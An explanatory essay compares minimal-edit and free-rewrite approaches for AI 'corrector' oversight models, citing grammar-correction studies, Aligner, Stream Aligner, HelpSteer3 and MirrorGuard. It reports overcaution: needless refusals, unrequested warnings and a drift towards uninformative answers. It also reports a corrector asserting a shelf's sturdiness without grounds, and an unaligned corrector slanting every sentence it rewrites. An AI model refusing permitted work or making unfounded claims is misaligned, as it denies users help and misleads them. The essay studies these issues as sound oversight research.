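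Small changes also make it easier to trace a fault. Kernel developers use git bisect to search a project's history for the change that introduced a bug. When each change is small, the search narrows the bug to a few lines. When a developer adds a lot of unused code and switches it on in a final patch, the search identifies the final patch, even though the bug is elsewhere. Similarly, if a corrector's edits are marked and one sentence of the returned version is false, readers can see which model wrote it. After a free rewrite, every sentence is attributed to the corrector, even if its error came from the draft.

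AI-written code has made reviewers' time scarcer. CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) says that "output scales infinitely, review does not". Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the open-source query engine DataFusion, describes being overwhelmed by the number and size of proposed changes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026). By mid-October 2026, the project had 500 proposed changes open. Lamb's *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) describes a change that began at more than 1,200 lines. After several rounds of revision, the project merged a 191-line version that showed much more clearly what had changed.

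These maintainers object to unrelated changes, but none of them asks for the smallest possible edit. Google's guide defines a small change as a focused one, whatever its line count. The Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* says that a single change belongs in one patch even if it touches many files, and kernel developers were displeased when somebody split the edits to one file into 500 patches. Most of what a free rewrite adds to a draft with one error is unrelated change.

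### The rewriter's own habits

A model that rewrites freely replaces the author's habits with its own. Some of these are only annoying, such as the remark "Okay, this is the corrected sentence:", which Goto and colleagues give as an example of irrelevant output. Others affect the content. Haque and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which rewards helpful and concise answers, may lead models to summarise or restructure text they should reproduce. In *Fact-based Text Editing* (2020), a model that rewrote drafts made needless substitutions and more factual errors than one that edited in place. Both models were far less capable than current ones, so the size of the difference means little now.

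The concern is more serious for oversight models, whose own alignment is unverified. If a corrector has a political slant or a flaw from its training, free rewriting allows it to affect every sentence, and one corrector may correct the output of many upstream models. Minimal editing confines the problem to a few changes that a person can check. This is only a partial safeguard, since even a one-character edit can do serious damage.

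### When the assumptions fail

These arguments assume that most of the draft is right, that its errors are local, and that the corrector can find them.

Most of a learner's essay is usually correct. In NUCLE, the collection that supplied the CoNLL-2014 training data, annotators marked 46,597 errors in 1,220,257 tokens, according to Wang and colleagues. That is fewer than four per hundred tokens, so a full rewrite puts a lot of correct text at risk. Factual drafts can be much worse. The unedited answers in Chen and colleagues' tests scored below half on attribution. When most of a draft is wrong, mistakes in copying it hardly matter because little of it is worth copying, and it contains little of the stronger model's knowledge to protect. Patches also stop being easier to review, since forty corrections on a page are harder to follow than a clean new page. If a person wrote the draft, preserving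 what they meant is still a reason to edit minimally, although a careful rewrite could preserve it too. A rewrite would still introduce the rewriter's habits, but that is probably a smaller drawback than keeping a bad draft.

An error often can't be fixed only where it appears. Ng and colleagues give the sentence "Social network plays a role in providing and also filtering information", where changing "network" to "networks" also requires changing "plays" to "play". That edit is still small, but software has harder cases. Contributors to DataFusion kept adding special cases to the code that plans subqueries, and each patch introduced new bugs that produced wrong results. Lamb and the other maintainers stopped the patches and began work on a general design. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes early AI-written fixes to a terminal emulator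 library as "surface-level band-aids over deeper terminal state bugs", though the more recent ones have mostly been roughly right.

When a draft needs a redesign, the argument from review still applies in a modified form, because developers can usually divide the redesign into steps that each have one purpose. The arguments from intent and copying are still reasons to preserve the parts outside the redesign, and the worry about the rewriter's habits applies to the parts being replaced. The argument about weaker correctors is still a reason not to rewrite, but it is no longer a reason to edit. A model that can't manage the redesign should report the fault and leave the draft to a more capable corrector.

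Even experts have difficulty finding errors. The two CoNLL-2014 annotators marked 2,397 and 3,331 errors in the same essays. Their agreement on which words needed correction was 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because a sentence can often be corrected in more than one way. The winning system found 30% of the errors. If a corrector can't find the error, the arguments from intent, copying and habits still count against rewriting, but minimal editing fixes nothing. It may even do harm, because a page that still recommends mixing bleach and ammonia now appears to have passed a check. A free rewriter might drop the sentence by luck, but it might also keep it, as Qwen3-8B kept the incomplete list of primes.

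A corrector may also change text that was already correct. The argument from review is strongest here, because with minimal edits a person can spot the mistaken change and undo it without losing the rest of the correction.

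## The case for rewriting freely

In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (2016), Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues argued that their field was pursuing the wrong goal. They gave the example of a learner who wrote "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." A minimal edit changes "shorten" to "shortened", which corrects the verb, but the sentence still sounds unnatural to a native speaker. They rewrote it as "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us."

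They blamed the way annotators worked. An annotator who must give every correction an error code looks for errors that have a code, such as a wrong tense, and tends to overlook wording that is merely odd.

### Grammatical but unnatural

To find out whether readers prefer minimal or fluent corrections, Sakaguchi and colleagues collected new corrections of the CoNLL-2014 test sentences from three experts on their team and 14 crowdworkers. For the minimal versions, they asked for the fewest changes that would make each sentence grammatical. For the fluent versions, they asked for whatever changes would make it look as if a native speaker had written it. The minimal versions contained about two changes per sentence, while the fluent ones contained about four when written by experts and seven when written by crowdworkers.

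Other crowdworkers then ranked the versions of 300 sentences by grammaticality and by how well they kept the meaning. A statistical model turned the rankings into scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Fluent, by an expert | 1.16 |
| Fluent, by a crowdworker | 0.98 |
| Original CoNLL-2014 correction | 0.54 |
| Minimal, by an expert | 0.27 |
| Minimal, by a crowdworker | −0.02 |
| Uncorrected | −2.93 |

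The judges clearly preferred the fluent versions. But an expert's minimal edit covered 78% of the distance between the uncorrected sentence and the expert's fluent version, so most of the benefit came from fixing the grammar.

Some of the fluent versions also changed the writer's meaning. One learner wrote that a genetic disorder may or may not be a hereditary disease, and that it is sometimes hard to find out whether one has it. A crowdworker wrote instead that genetic factors "can manifest overtly as disease, or simply be carried", and that this makes a predisposition hard to detect. The new claim may be more accurate, but it isn't the learner's. Fluent rewriting also depends more on taste than minimal correction does. Two experts produced the same minimal correction for 39% of sentences, but the same fluent one for only 15%.

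*JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) presents a test set based on the argument for fluency. It contains 1,511 sentences that learners wrote for the TOEFL English exam, each with four corrections by crowdworkers. In the paper's example, a learner wrote "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". The minimal edit changes this to "create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it", while the fluency edit changes it to "create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it".

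The minimal edit arguably fails even by its own standard, because the learner presumably meant that the impression was good, not that somebody created it well.

JFLEG, however, limited how freely annotators could rewrite. The instructions were to make each sentence sound natural, but edits "must be conservative" and should keep the original words, phrases and structure as far as possible. Although the annotators were aiming for fluency, they mostly made small repairs. When Napoles and colleagues examined 100 of the corrections, 69% contained a minimal edit (a change to one or two words that fixed an immediate error), 25% contained a fluency edit (anything larger, such as a reordered clause) and 17% contained both, so 52% contained only minimal edits and 8% only fluency edits.

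Napoles and colleagues also tested four correction systems. Human judges ranked a neural system from Cambridge first, yet it changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences the researchers inspected. It turned a learner's complaint that advertising leads to unplanned purchases into "First, please let me buy something bad." Current models are far better, but the main danger of a free rewrite is still a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

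### Faults without a location

The argument from fluency also applies to faults unrelated to grammar. If a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school and the draft offers three reasons, the whole draft has to be replaced, because Einstein did not fail mathematics. A diet plan might list sensible meals that add up to only 700 calories a day. The plan is dangerous, but a corrector that checks one meal at a time will find nothing to change. Similarly, an essay may introduce its main claim on the last page even though each sentence is sound on its own.

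Minimal editing can fix some of these cases. A larger portion at each meal would fix the diet without changing the menu. But minimal editing can't fix the Einstein draft well, because the draft gives three explanations of something that never happened. A correction at the top would leave the explanations in place, and deleting them would leave nothing.

How common such faults are depends on the text. For *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), Mita, Sakaguchi and colleagues asked three professional editors to revise the titles, abstracts and introductions of 64 research papers. In a sample of 16 papers, 56.9% of the edits addressed something other than grammar or fluency, such as clarity, readability or redundancy. But only the edits for consistency, 5.5% of the total, belonged to a category that always requires looking beyond the sentence. The editors also often disagreed on where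 to edit (their agreement averaged 0.32, where 1 is full agreement). If two out of three professionals see no need to change a passage, it is doubtful that it contains an error.

A single mistake can also have consequences in many places. Say that a draft itinerary has a flight landing on Monday when it lands on Tuesday. The hotel, the train, the museum ticket and the dinner reservation all follow from the arrival, so five dates are wrong. If a corrector goes through the plan line by line and catches each wrong date with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that it fixes all five is

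0.9^5 ≈ 0.59.

In the other 41% of cases, the traveller receives a plan with at least one wrong date, usually mixed with right ones. That may be worse than a plan in which every date is a day early, because the traveller might notice a consistent error and adjust for it. To fix all five dates 90% of the time, the corrector would have to fix each one about 98% of the time.

The assumption of independence is unfavourable to the minimal editor. Finding the real arrival date is a good reason to check everything that depends on it. If the corrector then catches either all of the dates or none, the chance of getting all five right rises from 59% to 90%. Even with independence, a second pass that catches 90% of what the first missed would get all five right 95% of the time. The result is still a minimal edit, because only the five wrong dates change.

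The rewriter can introduce errors into details that were correct. Suppose it detects the mistake 90% of the time and then rebuilds the whole plan from the arrival time, so that all five dates come out right. It must also copy the booking references, addresses and prices unchanged. If it copies each one correctly 99% of the time, a plan with 20 such details comes out entirely right 74% of the time. With 42 details the figure is 59%, the same as for the line-by-line editor.

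The rewriter's advantage also depends on using the whole text, which a model may not do even when it is given all of it. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) reports that language models with simple prompts can correct translations as well as human editors, but that they did not consistently do better when shown the full document instead of one segment at a time.

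### Anchoring on the draft

People who start from a draft tend to accept parts of it that they would never have written. This tendency, called anchoring, is a reason to doubt that a minimal editor will find the errors it is supposed to fix.

While editors attend to obvious faults, they can miss a mistake in meaning that does not make the sentence less fluent. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, observed this in ten students who corrected machine translations of TED talks from English into German. They call it the "telephone game" effect, after the game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line of people. In one talk, the machine wrote the name of a piece of software, cadnano, as "Caboano", and the error remained in the corrected version.

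Another of their examples suggests that editors would not necessarily do better by rewriting more. A speaker says "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The machine translated "today" as the time when the speaker looks. The student who corrected the sentence rewrote nearly all of it, replacing the verb, making the ocean plural and changing "today" to "daily", but it still described when the speaker looks. Qwen3-8B similarly kept an error from the draft when it copied the incomplete list of primes. Going back to the English sentence would have helped the student, and a minimal editor can do that too. Only a fresh answer avoids the draft's influence altogether, but it also discards whatever the draft got right.

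Kreutzer and colleagues report these cases as examples and do not say how common they were. They did measure the opposite fault. The students left only 3 of about 1,000 sentences untouched when they could rewrite, but left 273 unmarked when they could only mark errors.

Language models can combine the two faults. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) had models revise drafts by human translators. Qwen3 models left 1–3% of the drafts unchanged and Gemma-4 models 6–8%, far fewer than the human editor did. The models were slightly less likely to revise a draft the more literal it was, while the human editor was slightly more likely to (the correlation was −0.10 for one Qwen3 model and +0.03 for the human). These models therefore revised almost every draft without concentrating on literalness, the fault that the human editor cared about. Frequent editing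 also doesn't ensure a better text. In *LangMark* (2025), a test of correcting machine translations, GPT-4o was the only one of the models, all now old, that improved on the uncorrected output.

### Critique, then rewrite

If attending to wording makes a corrector miss faults, one remedy is to have it find the faults in a separate step before rewriting. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did this to produce training data for a harmless assistant. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then prompt the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and prompt it again to rewrite the answer to remove everything harmful, unethical or illegal. In its new answer, which keeps nothing from the draft, the model says that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and strongly advises against it.

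Bai and colleagues repeated the cycle four times for each prompt, choosing one of 16 written principles at random each time. They scored the results with preference models, which predict how people would rate an answer. Each revision made the answers more harmless but less helpful. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and larger models did about as well when the researchers told them to rewrite without a critique.

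Part of the lost helpfulness was unavoidable, because crowdworkers had written many of the prompts to provoke harmful answers, and a helpful reply to such a prompt is often harmful. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about drafts like the page on bathroom mould, where nearly all of the advice is worth keeping.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon et al., 2023) applied a similar loop to ordinary tasks. One model writes an answer, then comments on it and rewrites it up to four times. The gains varied widely by task. When GPT-4 wrote replies in a dialogue, the judge (also GPT-4) preferred the refined reply to the first one 74.6% of the time. When GPT-4 wrote a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15 to 45. On mathematics problems, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

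Madaan and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to the feedback. For 94% of its solutions, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain exceeded five points, so the model could rewrite solutions but was failing to detect which ones needed it.

Stronger models had the same difficulty two years later. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including law essays and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Over five rounds of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which requirements they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of almost 80 points. No real corrector would do so well, because listing the missed requirements nearly gives the model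 the marking scheme. Still, permission to rewrite seems to help little until the fault has been located, and a minimal editor needs to know where the fault is too.

### Training an editor on human feedback

The methods above prompt a general-purpose model. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead trained one model to give feedback and another to edit, using human examples of both.

Wang and colleagues took prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and had a range of other models answer them. Three to five people assessed each answer in a few sentences, beginning with how helpful it was. The researchers kept the three assessments that agreed most and gave them to a separate group, who used them to edit the answer. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries took part, and they edited 14,461 answers in total.

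The training data leaves out drafts that most annotators found perfectly helpful, since there was nothing to improve, and drafts that most found not helpful at all, since these would have needed a complete rewrite. The model therefore saw few examples of drafts that a corrector should leave alone or discard.

Wang and colleagues also wanted editors to limit their changes. In one case, the feedback on an answer about destination weddings criticised a generic point about "unique experiences". The edit they classed as good removed that point and kept the rest, while the bad one also cut a point about the local economy and added a paragraph on marriage law. The editor writes out the whole answer and may change any of it, but good edits of this kind are close to minimal.

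Wang and colleagues first trained Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the human edits. The resulting model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. They suspect this happened because training scored each token separately. Human editors kept most of the draft, so a model that copies all of it gets most tokens right. To counter this, they trained a reward model on pairs of edits. Half of the pairs compared a good edit with one that ignored the feedback, and the other half compared it with the unchanged draft. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the editing model from returning exact copies. It may also have taught the model that returning a draft unchanged is always a mistake, since the unchanged draft lost every comparison it was in.

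When the system runs, the feedback model writes ten assessments of a draft. The system discards any that describe the draft as perfectly helpful and gives the editor up to three of the others. Wang and colleagues tested the system on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, more than half of them about code. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, and the score is the percentage win rate.

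| Model that wrote the draft | Draft alone | After feedback and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 47.5 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 85.0 | 87.0 |

The last row is relevant to whether a weaker model can correct a stronger one, because the editor's parent model scores only 62.4 by itself. But the two-point gain is within the margin of error. When smaller 8-billion-parameter models provided the feedback and edits, Nemotron's score fell to 83.9 and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 18.3 to 15.8.

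Feedback mattered on these hard requests. Wang and colleagues trained an editor with feedback that brought Nemotron's score to 86.4, while an editor trained the same way but without feedback brought it to 84.5. When Nemotron criticised and edited its own answers, it scored 84.6, and its answers on another test became 63% longer. Aligner also edits without feedback, and its developers compared it directly with critique methods.

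The system's best score is 92.7, which in March 2025 put it ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4) and DeepSeek-R1 (92.3). To reach it, Wang and colleagues generated eight drafts per request, collected 16 useful comments on each, edited all the drafts and had another model choose the best one. Much of the gain came from having several answers to choose from. Picking the best of 16 unedited drafts scored 88.5 using similar compute. Editing added 2.5 points, for a score of 91.0 with the same model choosing, and a better model for choosing added the last 1.7.

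In a small test, human judges rated the full system's answer better than Nemotron's own in 16 cases, about the same in 21 and worse in 7 (about one in six). If editing made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would still occur about 9% of the time.

### Improvement rather than repair

Free rewriting is clearly better when the author wants to improve a text, not just correct it. Madaan and colleagues give the example of a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. It works, so a minimal editor should return it unchanged. A rewriter can replace the loop with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which gives the same answer almost at once however large N is. Another of their examples is an email that reads "Send me the data ASAP". It contains no error, but its author may well want a more polite version.

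Language learners may want either minimal edits or a free rewrite. Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that learners ultimately care about fluency, which is probably true of someone polishing a job application. They also accept that coded errors are useful to a student practising a particular point of grammar. A fluent rewrite obscures that point.

In all of these cases the author has asked for changes and can reject the result. The programmer can test the new function, and the sender can read the email before it goes out. The user of an oversight model never sees the draft, so they can't check the changes or reject them. They also have no attachment to the draft's wording, so they lose nothing if a corrector replaces a bad answer with a good one. But they depend entirely on the corrector's ability to tell whether its new answer is good or bad.

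## Oversight models that fit the correction to the draft

A corrector could adjust how much it changes to the quality of the draft, returning a good draft unchanged, touching up a fair one and replacing a bad one. In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave this rule to the models that prepared their training data: "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good."

Under this rule, the corrector deletes one sentence from the page on bathroom mould, discards the whole explanation of why Einstein failed mathematics, and makes no changes to an account of the fall of the Wall that gives the right year. The rule avoids the main drawbacks of both always editing minimally and always rewriting. But the corrector has to judge how bad a draft is before it can choose how much to change. A wrong judgement brings those drawbacks back, because the corrector will either rewrite text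 that was right or polish a draft it should have discarded.

### Copying and correcting in one model

Aligner (2024) is an early oversight model of this kind. It corrected models that are long out of date, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, but later correctors still use its design.

Its training data consists of triples of a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Ji and colleagues gathered about 27,000 questions, had open models such as Alpaca-7B and Vicuna answer them, and kept about 57,000 question-answer pairs after filtering. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. People wrote about 27% of the corrections, first making each answer harmless and then making it helpful as well. Answers that already met these principles stayed as they were, so y_c is identical to y_o in those triples.

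The training loss is

L(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)],

where μ_φ is the corrector, φ stands for its weights and E is the average over the triples. The corrector reads the question and the draft and predicts the corrected answer one token at a time. The more probability it gives to the right tokens, the lower the loss. Nothing in the formula refers to edit distance or abstention, so the model learns how much to change from the examples alone. A triple with a retained answer rewards exact copying, and a triple whose original answer was dangerous throughout rewards a complete rewrite.

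Ji and colleagues justify the loss with a short derivation. The user receives the output of two models in sequence, the upstream model π and the corrector. The probability that the pair produces y_c is a sum over every draft the upstream model might write, so it is at least as large as the contribution of the one draft in the data:

π′(y_c | x) ≥ μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) × π(y_o | x).

Taking negative logarithms gives an upper bound on the loss of the combined system. Only the first factor depends on the corrector, so developers can lower the bound without access to the upstream model's weights. The bound is loose because any particular long draft is very improbable. It shows that the objective is sensible, but it is a poor guide to how well the combined system will perform.

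Ji and colleagues trained the model to copy drafts before training it on corrections. In this warm-up, the target for each example is the draft itself. The model then trains on the real triples and has to learn only where to depart from the draft. Ji and colleagues compare this approach with residual networks in image recognition, whose layers pass their input through unchanged and add a learned difference.

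They tested the warm-up by using 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data for copying and measuring helpfulness and harmlessness on two safety datasets. The warm-up improved the final scores. They report that its effect peaked at 10,000 to 50,000 examples, but this wide range doesn't match the proportions well, since 50% of their 50,000-example training set is only 25,000. The experiment supports some practice in copying but doesn't establish how much. It also didn't measure how often good drafts came back unchanged.

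A corrector can copy too much of a draft. *HelpSteer3*'s developers had to train their editor not to return faulty drafts unchanged. Whether a corrector needs a push towards more or less copying probably depends on how much of each draft the training corrections keep.

### One direction that controls the size of the edit

Ji and colleagues also looked inside the corrector for a mechanism that sets how much it changes. They recorded the internal activations of the Llama2-7B version in two conditions, one associated with copying the draft and one with writing a correction. They subtracted one set from the other and extracted the main direction of difference, a vector V. Then they added a multiple of V to the model's activations while it wrote:

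steered activation = original activation + αV.

The average edit distance between draft and correction, measured in tokens and divided by the length of the draft, rose almost linearly with α, with an R² of about 0.93 (1 would be a perfect straight line). At the lowest α the model copied the draft, and at the highest it changed far more than usual.

The amount of change is therefore close to a single adjustable quantity inside this model. A developer could in principle turn it down for a strong upstream model and up for a weak one. The experiment doesn't show that larger edits were better, or that the unsteered model makes its largest edits to the worst drafts. Ji and colleagues argue that the early layers set the degree of correction according to the draft's quality and that later layers carry it out. Their published scans cover only the first 20 output tokens for two question-answer pairs,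 one corrected and one mostly copied, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

Prompting is a cruder form of control. When the researchers told the trained corrector to prioritize helpfulness, its corrections of GPT-4's answers beat its ordinary corrections on helpfulness by a net 21.7%.

### What the helpfulness figures mean

The Aligner paper reports in its conclusion that the 7-billion-parameter corrector raised helpfulness by an average of 68.9% across 11 upstream models. That figure is the mean of the gains on two tests, empathetic replies (82.5%) and dialogue summaries (55.2%). On the two safety datasets, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, helpfulness rose by an average of 27.6% and 16.1%, for a mean of 21.9%. The 21.9% figure is the relevant one for an oversight model because it comes from the same questions as the 23.8% gain in harmlessness.

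Neither percentage means that answers became that much more helpful. A judge compared each corrected answer with its draft, and the score is

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties).

Without ties, a score of 21.9% would mean that the correction won 61% of the comparisons and lost 39%. Ties would lower both shares, but the GPT-4 judge's prompt discouraged them. So the average gain can be respectable even if more than a third of the corrected answers are less helpful than the drafts they replaced.

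Gains also varied widely between upstream models. On HarmfulQA, Claude 2 gained 69.4%, and without it the average gain falls from 16.1% to 10.8%. Claude 2's original answers were very short, which left a lot of room to add something useful, and correction more than tripled their average length. Helpfulness fell for three models: by 1.0% for Vicuna-33B, 5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat. The two Llama models had already gone through safety training, and the 70B model gained only 4.1% in harmlessness on the same questions, which is a poor trade for the lost helpfulness. With 700 questions, though, chance could account for drops of this size, and neither the 2B nor the 13B corrector produced one.

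GPT-4 helped write the training corrections and also judged the results, which could have favoured Aligner. In a blind comparison on four upstream models, human raters gave scores close to GPT-4's, so any bias was probably not large.

Ji and colleagues also compared Aligner with two methods in which the upstream model criticises and revises its own answer. One uses the prompts from Constitutional AI, and the other is called Self-Critique. Each cell gives the net gain in helpfulness, then in harmlessness.

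| Upstream model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-Critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0 / +9.7 | +26.6 / +15.3 | +17.5 / +26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | +20.0 / +24.1 | +30.1 / +14.4 | +36.6 / +58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | +5.0 / +7.7 | +12.8 / −11.6 | +15.4 / +9.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5 / +27.4 | +15.0 / +11.1 | +17.8 / +19.5 |

Both critique methods improved GPT-4's helpfulness more than Aligner did, but improved its harmlessness less. This is roughly what one would expect when a small model corrects a large one. GPT-4 had more knowledge than the corrector and could add better material to its own answers, but it was less strict about harm. The comparison is less informative for weak upstream models such as Alpaca2-7B, because Aligner was trained on GPT-4's corrections, while Alpaca2-7B relied on its own critiques.

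On tests outside its training, the 7B corrector improved GPT-4's results by only 1.9% on code, 0.7% on general knowledge and 0.1% on mathematics. Ji and colleagues attribute the good results on unfamiliar tasks partly to the corrector's tendency to copy the original answer when a task is beyond its ability. Copying would be appropriate for a weak corrector, but a net gain near zero could also result from a few repairs offset by a similar number of harmful edits.

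### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner corrects an answer only after it is complete. In Stream Aligner, the upstream model writes one sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected version. This repeats until the answer is complete.

This suits errors that affect later text. In the itinerary with the wrong arrival day, a corrector that fixed the day in the first sentence would not have to find the four dates that depend on it, because the upstream model would derive them from the corrected day. It also leaves more of the work to the stronger model. Lou and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct on mathematics problems by 3.5%. A 70-billion-parameter corrector did only slightly better, with 3.6% after 15 rounds and 4.1% after 20. If the gain had come mainly from the corrector's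 own mathematical ability, the larger corrector should have outperformed the smaller one by more.

A 2-billion-parameter corrector, placed behind Llama2-70B-Chat for safety, raised harmlessness by up to 36.0%. The largest gain in helpfulness is uncertain because the paper reports it as 41.2% in the abstract and 76.1% in the results.

As more sentences were corrected, harmlessness kept rising, but helpfulness peaked and then declined, which Lou and colleagues attribute to verbosity. Each sentence may have been a fine continuation of the last even though the whole answer was too long. A corrector that sees only the text so far can't compare the finished answer with what the user needed. It also can't revise earlier sentences, so if the fifth meal in a diet plan shows that the first four were too small, those four stay as they are.

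### How a safety correction loses helpfulness

Verbosity is one of several ways a corrector can make an answer safer but less useful. The most obvious is unnecessary refusal.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured this for models that answer questions about images. One of their test sets contains harmless questions that look alarming, and the other includes questions that sound innocent but are dangerous given the picture, such as how to practise a golf swing when the picture shows a crowded office. Appending a safety reminder to the prompt, a common defence, raised the share of dangerous conversational questions that LLaVA-1.6-7B recognised from 2.5% to 32.3%, but also raised needless refusals from 7.3% to 32.7%.

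Their own method, SafeCoDe, has a separate model judge whether the question is safe given the image, then makes refusal words more or less likely in the first few tokens of the answer. It also compares the model's predictions for the actual image with those for a blurred-out version, and gives more weight to words that depend on the image. With Qwen3-VL-32B, needless refusals fell from 23.7% to 6.3% and recognition of dangerous conversational questions rose from 12.8% to 37.0%, though the method still misses 63% of the dangerous ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the refusals can be terse and formulaic even when refusing is right. Because the method controls only how an answer begins, it also can't remove one bad sentence from a good page. For the page on mould, it could produce an answer or a refusal, but the user would want the page without the bad sentence.

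A stronger general model answering from scratch would not necessarily be less cautious. GPT-4o refused 22.7% of the same harmless questions when it answered by itself.

A corrector that doesn't refuse may still delete useful detail. Aligner shortened the average answer from the three Llama2-Chat models by about a quarter. These models were known for long, cautious answers, so some of the deleted text was surely padding. But we can't tell from average lengths which sentences were deleted, and the 7B corrector's losses in helpfulness on HarmfulQA occurred mostly with these models.

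GPT-4's answers instead grew longer, from an average length of 80 to 128. GPT-4 often refused outright, and Ji and colleagues explain that Aligner added information to these refusals, including warnings about the risks and seriousness of the request. This may well be more useful than a bare refusal to someone who has asked about something dangerous. But if the corrector adds similar warnings to a good answer to an ordinary question, the reader has to read through unnecessary caveats.

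Corrections can also make answers bland. In one of the paper's examples, a parent is angry because a child watched YouTube after being told not to. Alpaca-7B's one-sentence draft recommends taking away the tablet. Aligner-7B replaces it with a paragraph that advises against taking the tablet away and recommends understanding, honest conversation and a system for earning back privileges. Many parents would prefer the new advice, but the draft was neither harmful nor false, so the correction only replaced one approach to parenting with another.

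Another example shows that a friendlier answer isn't always safer. A user is proud of a shelf built from odd parts. Llama2-70B-Chat's draft congratulates the user and invites questions about stability. The 13B corrector copies the congratulations word for word, then adds, "I'm sure your shelf will be sturdy and functional," a claim it cannot verify. The corrected answer is warmer and could well be rated more empathetic, but it reassures the user about the shelf's stability, which the draft sensibly left open.

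Further training can make the loss permanent. Ji and colleagues used Aligner-7B's corrections to retrain Alpaca-7B. When the model imitated the corrected answers, helpfulness rose by 14.0% and harmlessness by 63.7%. When it learned by reinforcement to prefer the corrected answer to the original, harmlessness rose by almost as much (62.6%), but helpfulness fell by 38.9%. A related preference method cut helpfulness by 51.3%. They attribute these drops to a drift towards conservative answers with little information, and note that refusing is an easy way to improve safety. The loss is not inevitable, since a larger model, Alpaca2-13B, gained 21.6% in helpfulness from the same reinforcement method.

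### Correcting an agent's reasoning

Two correctors from 2026 apply the copy-or-correct rule to agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. Before each action, the agent writes a short passage of reasoning, called a thought. The corrector treats the thought as a draft, and the agent reads the returned version before choosing its action. Correcting before the action matters because an agent may delete files or send a message, which a later correction can't undo.

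*MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrector for agents that operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Its instructions require it to return an agent's thought "verbatim, without any changes" if the thought is safe, helpful and logical. If the thought is unsafe or ignores a risk, the corrector must revise it so that the agent still pursues the user's goal safely. If the user's request is itself unsafe, the corrector must refuse it.

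Collecting dangerous actions on real computers would be risky and slow, so the training took place in a text simulation. A language model predicts the result of each action, while a structured record tracks files and windows so that a deleted file stays deleted. Another model labels each thought as safe or unsafe and writes corrections for the unsafe ones. Of the 24,383 training examples, 39.1% are safe thoughts that the corrector should copy. The rest need correcting, but the correction is often milder than a refusal. For example, the corrected thought may be to stop and ask before an operation that can't be reversed. When an agent was about to upload a folder to GitHub, the corrector added a step to inspect the files first, and the agent withheld the upload after finding sensitive data.

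Zhang and colleagues compared this 7-billion-parameter corrector with three alternatives on six agents. The first was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger general model, with almost the same instructions and no special training. The second was GuardAgent, an earlier system that writes a small program to check each proposed action and ends the task if the check fails. The third was Think Twice, a thought corrector trained on text-based tools but not on screens. The table shows averages over the six agents.

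| Defence | Unsafe, OS-Harm | Unsafe, RiOSWorld | Refused harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | – |
| General 72B model as corrector | 20% | 53% | 8% |
| GuardAgent (blocking) | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Think Twice | 26% | 42% | 62% |
| MirrorGuard | 2% | 12% | 5% |

The general model was given the same rule and had ten times the parameters, but it let most unsafe thoughts through. Training data seems to have mattered more than size. In a separate test on three kinds of risk, the researchers trained the same 7B model on examples that a language model had invented without the record of files and windows. One agent then behaved unsafely in 83.3% of cases on average, compared with 15.7% when the training examples came from the full simulation.

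Think Twice shows the danger of relying on a learned judgement. Its model was trained to recognise suspicious thoughts about text tools, but it classified most ordinary work as risky when given unfamiliar descriptions of screens. A corrector that fits its edits to the draft depends on an accurate assessment of the draft, and that accuracy may not carry over to a new setting.

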